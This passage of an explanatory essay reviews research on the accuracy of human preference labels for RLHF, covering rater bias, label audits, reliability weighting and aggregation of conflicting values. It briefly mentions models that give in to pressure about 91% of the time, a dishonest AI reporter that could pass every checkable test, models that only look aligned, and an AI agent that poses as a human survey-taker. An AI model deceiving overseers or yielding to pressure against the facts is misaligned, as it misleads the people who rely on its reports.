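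All the models date from 2023 or earlier, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current systems. The effect of tone is less likely to be out of date because it depends on the readers. It may even matter more now that the remaining errors are harder to spot, though people have also had several years to learn that chatbots can sound confident when they are wrong.

### Quick and considered answers

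For *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) collected quick and slow answers from the same people, which is relevant to whether raters would do better with more time. Owain Evans later co-wrote the proposal for truthfulness standards, but this project tried to predict people's considered judgements rather than the truth.

More than 800 people gave the probability that each of a series of statements was true. Some statements required an estimate, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg, and participants couldn't look anything up for these. Others were made by politicians and journalists, and participants could research them online. Participants gave their first answer after 15 seconds for estimates or 30 for political statements. They could then revise it twice, within about four minutes in total for estimates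 and eight for political statements.

People often started at 50% and grew more confident with time. Their slow answers were more accurate on average, but by less than the researchers had hoped. Four or eight minutes may be too little for hard questions, and people could stop early. In a pilot on Mechanical Turk, the researchers struggled to design a payment scheme that would make workers try hard without looking up the answers to the estimates, so they used volunteers who wanted to improve their judgement.

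The researchers wanted to predict careful human judgements without having to collect many of them. If checking a lecture for errors takes five hours, nobody can collect a million such checks, but a developer could collect many quick impressions and a few careful verdicts, then train a model to predict what people would conclude if they took the time. The researchers measured the average squared error of such predictions. For the estimation questions, always predicting 50% gave an error of 0.138. The best algorithm's error was 0.098 with all the slow answers in the training data and 0.112 when the researchers hid all but about 3% of them, so quick answers could replace many of the slow ones. For political statements, the best algorithm's error was 0.123, only slightly better than the constant guess's 0.137.

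The most successful methods relied on other people's answers to the same question and ignored its wording, so they could not have handled a question nobody had answered. Evans and colleagues judged their own dataset unsuitable for further work. People's considered answers were often uncertain and sometimes wrong, so a hypothetical algorithm that always predicted the correct answer with full confidence did worse than one that always predicted 50%. A perfect predictor of careful judgement would therefore reproduce people's errors.

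The alignment idea behind the project was more ambitious than its results. Evans's *Predicting Slow Judgment* describes an agent that takes whichever action people would approve of most after slow judgement. Such a system could make thousands of careful, human-like decisions a second and still be understandable to people. Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Oxford, presents the project in *Predicting Slow Judgments* as a simple case of *distillation*, which means training a fast system to predict the judgements of people who have had more time or help. RLHF also relies on predicting human judgements, but usually starts from quick ones.

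### Length, wording and layout

Length affects raters even when nobody mentions it. In the first study by Hosking and colleagues, scores rose with length until answers became repetitive. This is weaker evidence of bias than the effect of tone, because a longer answer may contain more of what the user asked for. A proper test would lengthen answers without adding information.

The design of the labelling screen also affects raters' judgements. In *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a course for survey researchers, Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter (2026) report an experiment with five versions of a screen for labelling offensive language. Depending on the version, raters called 52% to 59% of the items offensive and 27% to 34% hate speech. Models trained on the resulting labels differed in accuracy by two to three percentage points. The order of the items can also matter, since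 raters may compare each item with the last and tire as they go. Eckman and colleagues recommend showing each rater the items in a random order, which spreads the effect evenly but doesn't improve any single judgement.

Researchers have also changed people's preferences on purpose. Training a reward model requires assuming a rule by which raters choose, and if raters follow a different rule, the model learns the wrong reward. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to make people follow the assumed rule. In separate experiments with a delivery task, they showed raters extra information, trained them, and reworded the question. Later researchers cite the work as evidence that simple changes of wording or display can shift preferences. This is both worrying and useful to developers, who could use the same techniques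 to direct raters' attention to accuracy. But raters who follow a rule consistently can still be wrong about the facts they are judging.

### When a machine suggests the label

To save money, developers sometimes show raters a label from a model and ask whether it is right. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people on Prolific check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers attributed each figure to an AI but had prepared the figures themselves so they could plant errors.

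Raters caught 82% of the figures with a typing error and about 77% of those from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules to spot, even though the rules were on the screen. In one case, the suggested figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the relevant rule, and only 21% of raters judged it correctly.

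Half the raters had to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work made them reject fewer suggestions. They accepted more errors, which the researchers stress in their summary, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other raters. Whether this trade-off is acceptable depends on which mistake does more harm, and for truthfulness that is usually accepting an error.

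Promising a bonus to the most accurate tenth of raters made no clear difference, and neither did whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. Raters who had expressed more scepticism about AI in a survey a week earlier were more accurate, mainly because they accepted fewer errors. Fewer than half the raters had taken that survey, and the researchers didn't manipulate scepticism, so making raters more sceptical might not make them more accurate.

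When there is no clear right answer, suggestions from a language model can sway raters' judgement. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, asked 410 people to label the themes in quotations from community discussions, including conversations in New York about health and vaccination. Some saw no suggestions. Others saw the model's labels as plain text, as text that named AI as the source, or as options already highlighted. Suggestions didn't make raters faster, although raters who saw them had an extra question to answer. The suggestions generally made raters more confident, and they moved the labels towards the model's choices.

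The researchers then graded language models against the raters' majority labels. The models scored significantly higher against labels from raters who had seen the suggestions. Because the themes were so open to interpretation, the suggestions may have improved some labels, but they also made the test less independent. When people create gold labels with a model's help, a developer who grades a model against those labels is partly measuring how persuasive the suggestions were.

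### Raters who defend the answer they rejected

A comparison can also be doubtful because the rater's preference was weak. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested this with *choice blindness*, an effect that psychologists first showed with photographs of faces. People chose the more attractive of two faces, the experimenter secretly handed them the other photograph, and most then explained why they had chosen it.

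Wu had 50 people on Prolific each compare 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's public preference data. In four of the 20 trials, Wu then showed them the answer they had rejected, told them they had chosen it, and asked why. Raters objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. One rater had chosen an answer that explained Lucifer's name by reference to the planet Venus. In the answer swapped in, Lucifer was itself a planet, and the rater praised that answer as specific and accurate.

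Wu argues that choices this easy to replace are an unstable basis for training, but the experiment doesn't show that the first choices were unreliable. Raters made them before the swap, and an ordinary labelling system doesn't swap the answers afterwards. Raters may have forgotten the exact text, trusted the page over their memory, or noticed and said nothing. In 34.5% of the swaps, the explanation matched the answer the rater had originally chosen, which suggests that some trace of the preference survived. In 21% it matched the answer swapped in, and in 35.5% it was too vague to match either. These shares are approximate because language models did the initial sorting of the explanations.

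The direct test would show people the same pair again on another day, without a swap, and count how often they change their minds. Wu lists this as future work. For now, the swaps are better evidence against relying on written explanations, because developers who ask raters to justify their choices may get fluent reasons for choices the raters never made.

Average preferences can be stable even if individual choices vary. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a benchmark of people's preferences about advertisements in chatbot answers, reports a test that repeatedly split the ratings into random halves and estimated preferences from each. The reliability was 0.966 in one condition and 0.975 in the other, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. The average preference is therefore repeatable, but it would also be repeatable if most raters made the same mistake.

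Replacing people with language models doesn't clearly solve the problem. Wu told fifteen models that they had chosen the answer they had actually rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected the claim when they could still see their original reasoning. But when the experimenter pressed models to reconsider a choice, the typical model gave in about 91% of the time.

### What flipped labels do to a reward model

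Wu also measured how wrong labels affect reward models. He took about 160,000 comparisons from the same dataset, flipped between 10% and 50% of them at random, and trained reward models on them. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the *reward margin*, the average amount by which the chosen answer outscores the rejected one, for a model with 86 million parameters. For a model with 2 billion parameters, it took 33% to halve the margin. The smaller model's accuracy at predicting held-out choices fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% flipped and 4.5 points with 30%.

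The Bradley–Terry model explains much of this contrast. If a share p of raters prefer answer A, and random flips reverse a share s of the labels, A now wins

0.5 + (1 − 2s)(p − 0.5)

of the comparisons. Take the pair from earlier in which 73% preferred one answer, a gap of 1 point. With 30% of labels flipped, that answer wins 59% and its lead shrinks to 0.37 points. The lead halves at about 23%. But the answer stays ahead until half the labels are wrong, and accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead. Halving every difference in reward has the same effect on the training objective as doubling β, so random flips mainly weaken training, and a developer could compensate with a smaller β.

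Label errors do more harm than this when a reward model is trained on limited data. With 30% of labels flipped, the smaller model ranked about 20% of test pairs differently from the version trained on the original labels. The correlation between its scores and response length also rose from 0.16 to 0.29. When Wu flipped the labels on the 30% of pairs with the narrowest margins, 40% of the model's rankings reversed, compared with 23% when he flipped the 30% with the widest margins. Real mistakes probably cluster among close pairs, so random flips may understate the harm. The original labels also contained errors, which audits of the dataset have tried to estimate.

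Wu then had the reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each prompt. When scored by the model trained on the original labels, the picks of a model trained with half the labels flipped were no better than random. Because a reward model did the scoring, this part of the experiment doesn't show how people would have judged the answers. It also can't detect errors that the original raters shared.

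### From crowdworkers to trained raters

Most of these raters had a few screens of instructions and no supervisor. Eckman and colleagues say it is better to test raters on gold labels before they start, encourage them to report unclear instructions early, and monitor agreement while they work. But they say raters commonly get written instructions without feedback and start production at once, with quality checked only afterwards. The experiments therefore resemble much ordinary labelling, though their raters may have been paid better than many crowdworkers.

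Training seems most likely to help with the accounting errors in the study by Beck and colleagues, because a teacher could explain the rule, let raters practise and correct their mistakes. The bonus may have failed because raters were already trying but lacked the understanding, though it was also small and most people could not expect to win it. Wu acknowledges that the swap would be harder to carry out on professional platforms, many of which keep both answers on the screen.

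The effect of confident writing is harder to predict. Hosking and colleagues suggest that training raters and rewarding them properly might reduce it, but they didn't test this. Even raters who have learned to be wary of an authoritative tone need knowledge of the subject, or time to look up a claim, to judge whether it is true. If their supervisor measures only speed or agreement, they have little reason to look it up.

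Because the researchers deliberately varied the tone or suggested label, the experiments can show that these change judgements, but not how often a particular company's raters miss errors. A developer could measure that by slipping confident and cautious versions of answers with known errors into its raters' normal workload and counting how many of each they accept.

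## Audits of collected preference data

A finished preference dataset holds only prompts, pairs of answers and a record of which answer a rater chose. Someone who inherits one usually doesn't know which answers are wrong, unlike an experimenter who plants the errors. To audit the labels, researchers can compare them with other people's judgments of the same pairs, repeat judgments from the original raters, or scores from models trained elsewhere. Any of these can be wrong too, so an audit directly measures only disagreement, and researchers have to argue that a disagreement reflects a labeling error.

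Researchers have audited HH-RLHF more than most datasets. HH-RLHF (the "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless") is the public Anthropic preference data that Wu used for his swaps. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful and honest of two answers, or the more harmful one when their task was to provoke bad behaviour. Workers on Mechanical Turk produced about 80% of the data. Anthropic judged workers mainly by how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, guessing that people who wrote well would also judge well. It did not filter workers by the quality of their labels. When the researchers checked afterwards, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, which they called poor, though they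 thought quality had probably improved during the project.

### Agreement and chance

Even 63% sounds better than it is. Two people tossing coins would agree on half of all pairs. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two raters, subtracts this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If each rater chooses the first and second answer equally often, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is (0.63 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 0.26. This means the raters' agreement is about a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

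Raters agree by chance more often when most items get the same label. If two raters each mark 90% of answers as safe without reading them, they agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and their kappa is zero. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (Kraus and Kroll, 2025) therefore advises against relying on raw percentages. It recommends Cohen's kappa for two raters, Fleiss' kappa when a larger group judges every item, and Krippendorff's alpha when some raters skip some items.

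Other projects had higher agreement than Anthropic's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) collects figures from OpenAI's early experiments, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports them for InstructGPT. The kappas below assume that raters chose each option equally often.

| Data | Who agreed with whom | Raw agreement | Chance | Kappa |
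|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2019, four options | Researchers with one another | 60% | 25% | 0.47 |
| OpenAI, 2019, four options | Researchers with raters | 38% or 46%, by task | 25% | 0.17 or 0.28 |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with one another | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | Researchers with raters | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| InstructGPT, 2022 | Raters who made the training data | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
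| InstructGPT, 2022 | Raters who made none of it | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| HH-RLHF, 2022 | Researchers with raters | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |

OpenAI's raters agreed with its researchers more often in 2020 than in 2019. OpenAI supervised the raters more closely in 2020, but the tasks had also changed. The researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of summaries, so by 2020 the raters had little to gain from agreeing with them more.

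None of these numbers measures the raters' accuracy. If Anthropic's researchers were always right, its crowdworkers were right 63% of the time. If the two groups were equally accurate and erred independently, each was right about 76% of the time, since 0.76² + 0.24² is roughly 0.63. If both groups tended to believe confidently stated falsehoods, they could agree 63% of the time while each was right less often than that.

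Some disagreement between raters comes from the question they are asked. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Two raters can see the same strengths in both answers and still differ on whether usefulness outweighs risk, and this difference looks like noise if only an overall preference is recorded.

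### Weighing raters by their reliability

A developer who distrusts single labels can buy three per item and take the majority, at three times the price. If each rater is right 60% of the time and they err independently, the majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 65%, a gain of five points. If the same features mislead all three raters, so that they always vote together, the majority is still right only 60% of the time.

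Giving more weight to more accurate raters works better than counting every vote equally. Suppose a rater who is right 90% of the time chooses answer A, and two who are right 60% of the time choose B. If A is better, the probability of those votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.036. If both answers were equally likely to be better before the vote, the odds are now four to one for A, so the outvoted rater has an 80% chance of being right.

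The difficulty is finding out who is right 90% of the time when nobody has an answer key. The statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method for this in 1979, and it needs only the labels themselves:

1. Take the majority label on each pair as a provisional truth.
2. Estimate each rater's error rates by comparing their labels with it.
3. Use those error rates to recompute the probability that each answer is the better one, as in the example.
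4. Re-estimate the error rates from these probabilities, and repeat until the numbers settle.

It can work because accurate raters agree with everyone more often. If raters i and j have accuracies p_i and p_j and err independently on balanced choices, the rate a_ij at which they agree satisfies

2a_ij − 1 = (2p_i − 1)(2p_j − 1)

In the example, the good rater agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, while the others agree with each other 52% of the time. From these rates, the good rater's value of (2p − 1)² is 0.16 × 0.16 / 0.04, or 0.64, so p, the rater's accuracy, is 90%. But it takes thousands of shared pairs to distinguish 52% agreement from chance.

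Shared bias distorts this method more than it distorts a simple majority vote. Suppose two raters always choose the more assertive answer, which is correct in 60% of pairs, and a third looks everything up and is always correct. The first two agree with each other every time, and with the third 60% of the time. The same formula then estimates the first two raters' accuracy at 100% and the third's at 60%, the reverse of the true values. A developer who weighted raters by these estimates would give more weight to the two who never checked their answers.

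Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, apply the method to two public datasets with several raters per pair. They allow three labels (one answer, the other, or a tie) and estimate nine probabilities for each rater:

C_tk = P(rater gives label k when the true label is t)

A rater's reliability is the average of the three entries where k = t, so someone labelling at random would score 0.33. MultiPref's 227 raters averaged 0.646, and most of those below 0.4 had labelled too few items for a stable estimate. The other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each label position in the file as one person. The six resulting scores ranged from 0.479 to 0.699, but they may not correspond to individual raters.

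The share of ties rose from 12% under equal weighting to 29% in MultiPref and 32% in HelpSteer2. Many apparent preferences were close splits, which Huang and colleagues dropped from training. They also gave somewhat less weight to pairs on which reliable raters disagreed. At their reported setting, a three-to-two split among equally reliable raters still counts 58% as much as a unanimous vote.

Training results improved modestly in most cases, though a few scores fell. One model's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, rose from 43.7% to 46.6% under direct preference optimisation. Discarding the pairs that raters had marked as uncertain was enough alone to bring it to 45.2%. The largest gains, including one from 69% to 85% on another benchmark, came with a training method unusually sensitive to bad data. Language models judged the answers on both benchmarks, so the results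 don't establish that people would prefer the new answers or that the answers were more accurate.

### Checking labels against models

The HH-RLHF dataset has only one human label per pair, so its raters can't be compared on the same pair. In *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024) instead checked its labels against eight reward models that scored well on a public benchmark. All eight models agreed with the human label on 37% of pairs. Between one and three agreed on 19%, and none agreed on 7%. These last two groups make up the "over 25%" that later writers often quote.

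Some of the labels are hard to defend. When one user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, the rater preferred an answer that suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needed over one that suggested a bed and toys. But 26% isn't an error rate. Yeh and colleagues had three people judge 160 of the pairs again and explain their choices, with "both are good" and "both are bad" added as options. Among pairs where no model agreed with the original label and most of the new judges also rejected it, they attributed 64% to plain mistakes. That comes to less than 5% of the dataset, though there may also be mistakes among the pairs on which the models were divided.

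The remaining pairs were doubtful for other reasons. Five or more models rejected 39% of the labels in the harmlessness part of the dataset, compared with 21% in the helpfulness part. For the harmlessness pairs, the new judges often said that both answers were bad, in which case the original choice wasn't necessarily a mistake. The new judges disagreed with each other mainly because they had different thresholds for what counts as good enough, used different criteria, or were judging requests that were a matter of taste.

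Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) report a much higher figure for HH-RLHF in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels a trained classifier confidently contradicts. It flagged 39% of HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, a dataset built from Reddit votes. It flagged only 3.6% of HelpSteer, whose human raters scored answers from 0 to 4.

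Pan and colleagues study reward models that learn a label for each answer separately. They count 321,600 samples in HH-RLHF, twice its number of comparisons, so they seem to have split every pair into a "chosen" and a "rejected" answer. A HelpSteer score describes one answer, but these labels depend on both answers in a pair, and a good answer is rejected whenever the other is better. We therefore can't conclude that HelpSteer's raters were ten times as careful.

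Judging an answer without seeing its rival can by itself produce many false alarms. Suppose the quality of answers is spread evenly from 0 to 1, each answer meets a random rival, and raters always pick the better one. An answer with quality 0.6 then wins 60% of the time. Someone who sees only one answer does best to guess "chosen" if its quality is above 0.5 and "rejected" otherwise, and will be right 75% of the time. A quarter of the labels contradict the best guess even though every label is correct. If rivals are usually close in quality, the share approaches half. The 39% may therefore reflect the format of HH-RLHF more than the quality of its raters. The 26% from Yeh and colleagues is the better guide, since their models compared both answers.

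Even that comparison is partly circular, because reward models learn from earlier judgements by people and other models. If raters in general favour assertive answers, the models will too, and the labels that look wrong will include those from the few raters who checked the facts. Yeh and colleagues cleaned the dataset and trained a model on it. GPT-4 judged this model's answers as good as or better than those of a model trained on the original data in up to 77% of comparisons. But reward models like theirs often learn from UltraFeedback, a dataset that GPT-4 scored, so the cleaning may have moved the data towards GPT-4's preferences. The new human judgements provide some independent support, because the more models agreed with a label, the more of the three judges did too.

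A model can also agree with a crowd's average rating more closely than the crowd's own members do. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a benchmark of whether assistants support people's control over their own decisions, 468 people on Prolific rated 900 answers. OpenAI's o3 agreed with the average human score at an alpha of 0.583, where 1 is perfect, while individual raters agreed with the average of the other raters at only 0.320. Averaging removes much of the raters' individual noise, and a model that has learned what people typically say can come close to that average. The researchers reviewed the cases where o3 and the raters differed and tended to side with o3. This is some evidence that o3 was right as well as typical, though the researchers had no answer key either.

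### Asking the same rater again

Comparing a rater with other judges can't show whether the rater had an opinion at all. In surveys, people often answer questions they have never thought about. The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that on some issues the same people gave almost random answers when asked again months later. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that much of the data used to train language models has this problem.

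One paper places preference labels on a spectrum. At one end are *non-attitudes*, answers from people who have no view and want to finish the task. Next come *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice, and which carry some information. At the other end are settled preferences. The paper treats misread questions and similar failures of the task separately, as measurement artefacts. To tell these apart, it proposes showing a rater the same item on another day, rewording it, reversing the order of the options, and asking several questions about the same value. None of these tests would detect that one rater consistently takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean comforting.

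Existing datasets contain a few accidental repeats. In PRISM, Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases where one person had scored an identical exchange at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They classed 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One participant gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The analysis included only inconsistent cases, so the proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are. PRISM's participants also scored several answers side by side, and a greeting may look worse next to a better one. Ordinary preference data may be steadier than these scores, because comparing two answers cancels any shift that affects both equally.

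PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, makes it possible to test whether wording affects the ratings. On three pairs of prompts that Ghafouri and colleagues judged equivalent, 16.7% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points out of 100. One rater gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

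The less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings that were 13 points lower on average than those of the more consistent half. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent raters, the majority judgment of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistency biases the data in one direction instead of averaging out.

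The rating scale is another possible explanation. Someone who rates nearly everything at 95 or above will rarely give the same item two ratings 15 points apart, so a harsh rater will look consistent whether or not they read carefully. Removing inconsistent raters would then leave the harsh ones, and more prompts would count as harmful. The 18.6% shows how much the choice of raters matters, but the new labels aren't necessarily better, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering improves a reward model. Developers also couldn't use people's backgrounds to screen for consistency in advance, since demographics, ideology and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency.

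### When raters really disagree

Two raters who are each consistent may still disagree, and whether one of them is wrong depends on the task. Kraus and Kroll distinguish tasks by how much they rely on the rater's own beliefs. Counting the mentions of a name in a document has one right answer, so disagreement is noise. Deciding whether a remark is sexist draws on people's experience, and Kraus and Kroll would keep that disagreement as data. Stricter instructions can suppress it without improving the labels. They describe researchers who defined television violence so rigidly that their coders agreed closely, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as a crime series full of fights.

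PRISM was built to record this second kind of disagreement. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries, who held 8,011 conversations with 21 models in late 2023. Participants chose their own topics, but in about two-thirds of the conversations the topic had to be controversial or related to their values. They rated up to four models' answers to their opening message on a slider that didn't show the numerical score.

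Before the conversations, most of this varied group of participants said it was very important that a model be factual. Their views on whether it should reflect their own values ranged across the whole scale, averaging 54 out of 100. The survey answers only weakly predicted what participants later rewarded, so people who said they valued factuality may not have chosen the more accurate answer.

The ranking of models depended on who was asked. One Mistral model ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than it did overall, and a small Llama model ranked seven places lower among those in Asia. Some of this must be chance, because random groups of 100 participants also produced very different orders among the top ten. Kirk and colleagues then let different groups choose a single model for everyone. Average satisfaction across the US sample was higher when 100 white Americans chose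 than when a representative 100 did, but non-white participants were worse off. Even the best model for the US sample was a participant's favourite in only 45% of the sets of up to four in which it appeared. PRISM's coverage is limited, since all its participants spoke English and worked on Prolific, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

Some prompts have several acceptable answers. Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaysia was formed. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) open *Hidden Consensus* with this example. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge answers to 107 prompts, most about contested local matters. Three raters saw each prompt with three answers and could accept any number of them. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted two or more answers, so keeping only the most popular one would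 discard an answer that most raters also accepted.

The 79% doesn't establish that several cultural viewpoints coexist, which is how Chua and colleagues interpret it. Their participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted each answer at random at that rate, a majority would have accepted two or more answers on about 80% of prompts. Participants unanimously accepted several answers on 21.5% of prompts, close to the 18% expected by chance. Their written reasons are better evidence. For example, two of three participants accepted an answer about the use of Malay in private companies because it explained the tension between national identity and office practice, even though all three had accepted a more pragmatic answer. The study does establish that a forced choice would have hidden how many answers people found acceptable.

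### What averaging does to conflicting values

A reward model turns disagreement among raters into a ranking. If 60% of raters prefer a blunt answer and 40% a gentle one, the blunt answer scores 0.41 points higher. After training at β = 0.1, the model gives the blunt answer 98% of the time. The true answer in the muscle example reached the same share when half the raters checked, which did no harm because the majority was right, but here 40% of people almost always get the answer they didn't want.

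With three answers, the result can also depend on options that hardly anyone likes. Suppose 55% of raters rank A above B above C, and 45% rank B above C above A. If raters compare every pair equally often, a fitted Bradley–Terry model ranks the answers by average win rate. A wins 55% of its comparisons, but B wins 72.5% because everyone prefers it to C. The reward model therefore puts B first, although a majority prefers A to both alternatives. If the developer had left out C, A would have come first.

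B may well be the fairer choice, since nobody ranks it last, but nobody decided that it should win. Social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, at least makes the rule for choosing explicit. A developer could choose whichever answer beats every rival in a head-to-head vote, which here is A. But such an answer may not exist, because majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Another rule, used in the MaxMin-RLHF method, is to train the model to serve the worst-served group as well as possible. This protects minorities, but someone has to define the groups, and a small one can determine the outcome for everybody. Arrow's theorem, from 1951, shows that no method of ranking three or more options from people's individual rankings can satisfy a short list of conditions that most people would find reasonable.

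Developers could avoid the vote by training a separate reward model for each user or group. This requires far more labels per person and a record of who gave each one. Huang and colleagues found few public datasets with several ratings per pair, and many don't identify their raters. Personalisation can also reduce truthfulness, because a reward model fitted to someone who believes that muscle turns into fat would learn to reward answers that agree. Kirk and colleagues raise the related concern that people's preferences can go against their own interests when they lack information. Fair voting rules are useful when people want different things from a model, but they can't settle factual questions such as what happens to unused muscle.

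### Raters who pass the work to a model

All these methods assume that a person gave the label. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They used keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text to estimate that workers had used a language model for 33–46% of the summaries. The sample was small, and summarising is a task that people are especially likely to give to a chatbot.

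In a later experiment on Prolific, the same group and others found that about 30% of workers used a model for a similar task when the instructions didn't mention model use. Asking workers not to use a model and blocking copy and paste cut this by about half. However, summaries by workers who had been asked not to use a model kept fewer of the important details.

Blocking copy and paste works only if a person is at the keyboard. In 2025, the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI agent that completes online surveys by itself. It keeps a consistent invented background and imitates human mouse movements and typing errors. The agent passed 99.8% of standard attention checks, so passing one no longer shows that a person was paying attention. The result doesn't show how many raters use such agents.

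Preference labels are harder than summaries to protect from raters who consult a language model, because a comparison is a single click and leaves no text for a classifier to examine. The audits described above are also unlikely to expose these raters. If they all consulted the same model, they would agree closely, so the Dawid–Skene method would rate them as highly reliable. Their choices would probably match those of a committee of reward models better than a careful person's would, and they might well give the same answer when asked again. To catch them, a developer would need pairs that popular models are known to judge wrongly, with gold labels from people it had watched do the labeling.

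## What researchers and raters report about producing the data

Researchers who audit a finished dataset can seldom tell how a bad label came about. The people who ordered or produced the labels often have an explanation, but they are describing their own work from memory and rarely have gold labels to check it against.

### What alignment researchers wanted to buy in 2022

In the summer of 2022, two recent graduates considered founding a company to supply human data for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people want. They suspected that existing vendors served this research badly, because it tends to need unusually skilled raters. They interviewed about 15 alignment researchers, most of them chosen because their work relied on human data. They asked about actual projects and problems because people may praise a business idea out of politeness even if they wouldn't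 pay for it.

They decided not to go ahead. Most of the customers they spoke to were fairly happy with their vendors, especially Surge, and several large developers were building teams of their own. No lab described human data as a bottleneck that it would go to great lengths to remove.

One person at OpenAI estimated that collecting the data took about 60% of the effort of the team behind WebGPT, a model trained to answer questions by searching the web. Surge found the raters, while OpenAI built the labelling screens and ran most of the project. OpenAI's staff had trouble getting highly competent raters for steady hours, and a very small share of the raters often supplied most of the data. A large dataset can therefore reflect the habits of a few people. One researcher said that explaining an idea reliably was often more work than doing the task, so improving quality took the team's own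 time as well as money.

Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, had Surge's workers write prompts that would lead a model to describe someone getting injured. Turnaround was slow at first but pretty good by the end. Redwood's staff attributed most of the remaining difficulty to people being slower and messier than code, which no vendor could change.

The clearest demand for better feedback came from a researcher who hadn't yet tried Surge. The researcher wanted scores from 1 to 10 but often settled for comparisons because the team didn't trust its raters to score reliably. The team had recently spent a month screening raters, preparing test examples and rewording instructions, and would have paid about three times as much for much better feedback.

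Subtle judgements, such as how true a statement is or how well a study is designed, were among the hardest kinds of data to buy, and they are also what training for truthfulness needs most. Expertise was also scarce. One team had given up on collecting feedback about code quality because software engineers cost too much, and a Surge representative told another researcher that the company had no real pool of medical experts.

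The customers' satisfaction is weak evidence that the labels were accurate. A buyer can easily see whether data arrives on time and follows the instructions, but needs gold labels to check whether raters accepted well-written falsehoods. The founders were investigating demand and reported no error rates.

### Whether better data makes models safer

80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation for people who want to do good, had recommended this kind of work earlier in 2022. Many proposals for supervising capable AI systems need people to do more than pick the better answer. Raters might judge whether a critique of an argument is sound, break a hard question into easier ones, or examine the output of tools that interpret a neural network. 80,000 Hours also argued that AI companies would be more likely to adopt such methods if the staff and software for collecting the data already existed.

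The founders also argued, more simply, that if future AI systems learn human values from feedback, they will learn its mistakes too, so more accurate labels should help directly.

One reader of their account agreed that researchers can't test a complicated method of supervision unless their raters reliably read and follow the instructions. But the reader argued that replacing raters who believe common misconceptions with better-educated ones would not scale. Better-educated raters would get the muscle question right, but with a more capable model they would face other questions that they get wrong. This argument seems right, although users who ask about muscle today would still benefit from the better raters.

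The founders also considered how the work might do harm. Better data might produce models that only look aligned and give developers a false sense of security. It would also make models more useful, which could draw more investment into AI. They judged that these risks did not outweigh the benefits, on the rule of thumb that whatever improves the alignment of current models is worth pursuing. 80,000 Hours was more cautious. It thought making today's systems safe and useful probably requires different work from doing so for much more powerful ones, and it wanted people in the field who would change direction if necessary. The rule of thumb also does not address the diamond-in-the-vault argument, in which a dishonest reporter could pass every test people can check.

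### From a niche to an industry

The founders guessed correctly that human feedback would become a much bigger business. Scale was valued at about $7 billion when they looked at it. By 2025 it was valued at more than $29 billion, after an investment by Meta, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Surge had $1.2 billion in revenue in 2024, before taking any outside investment.

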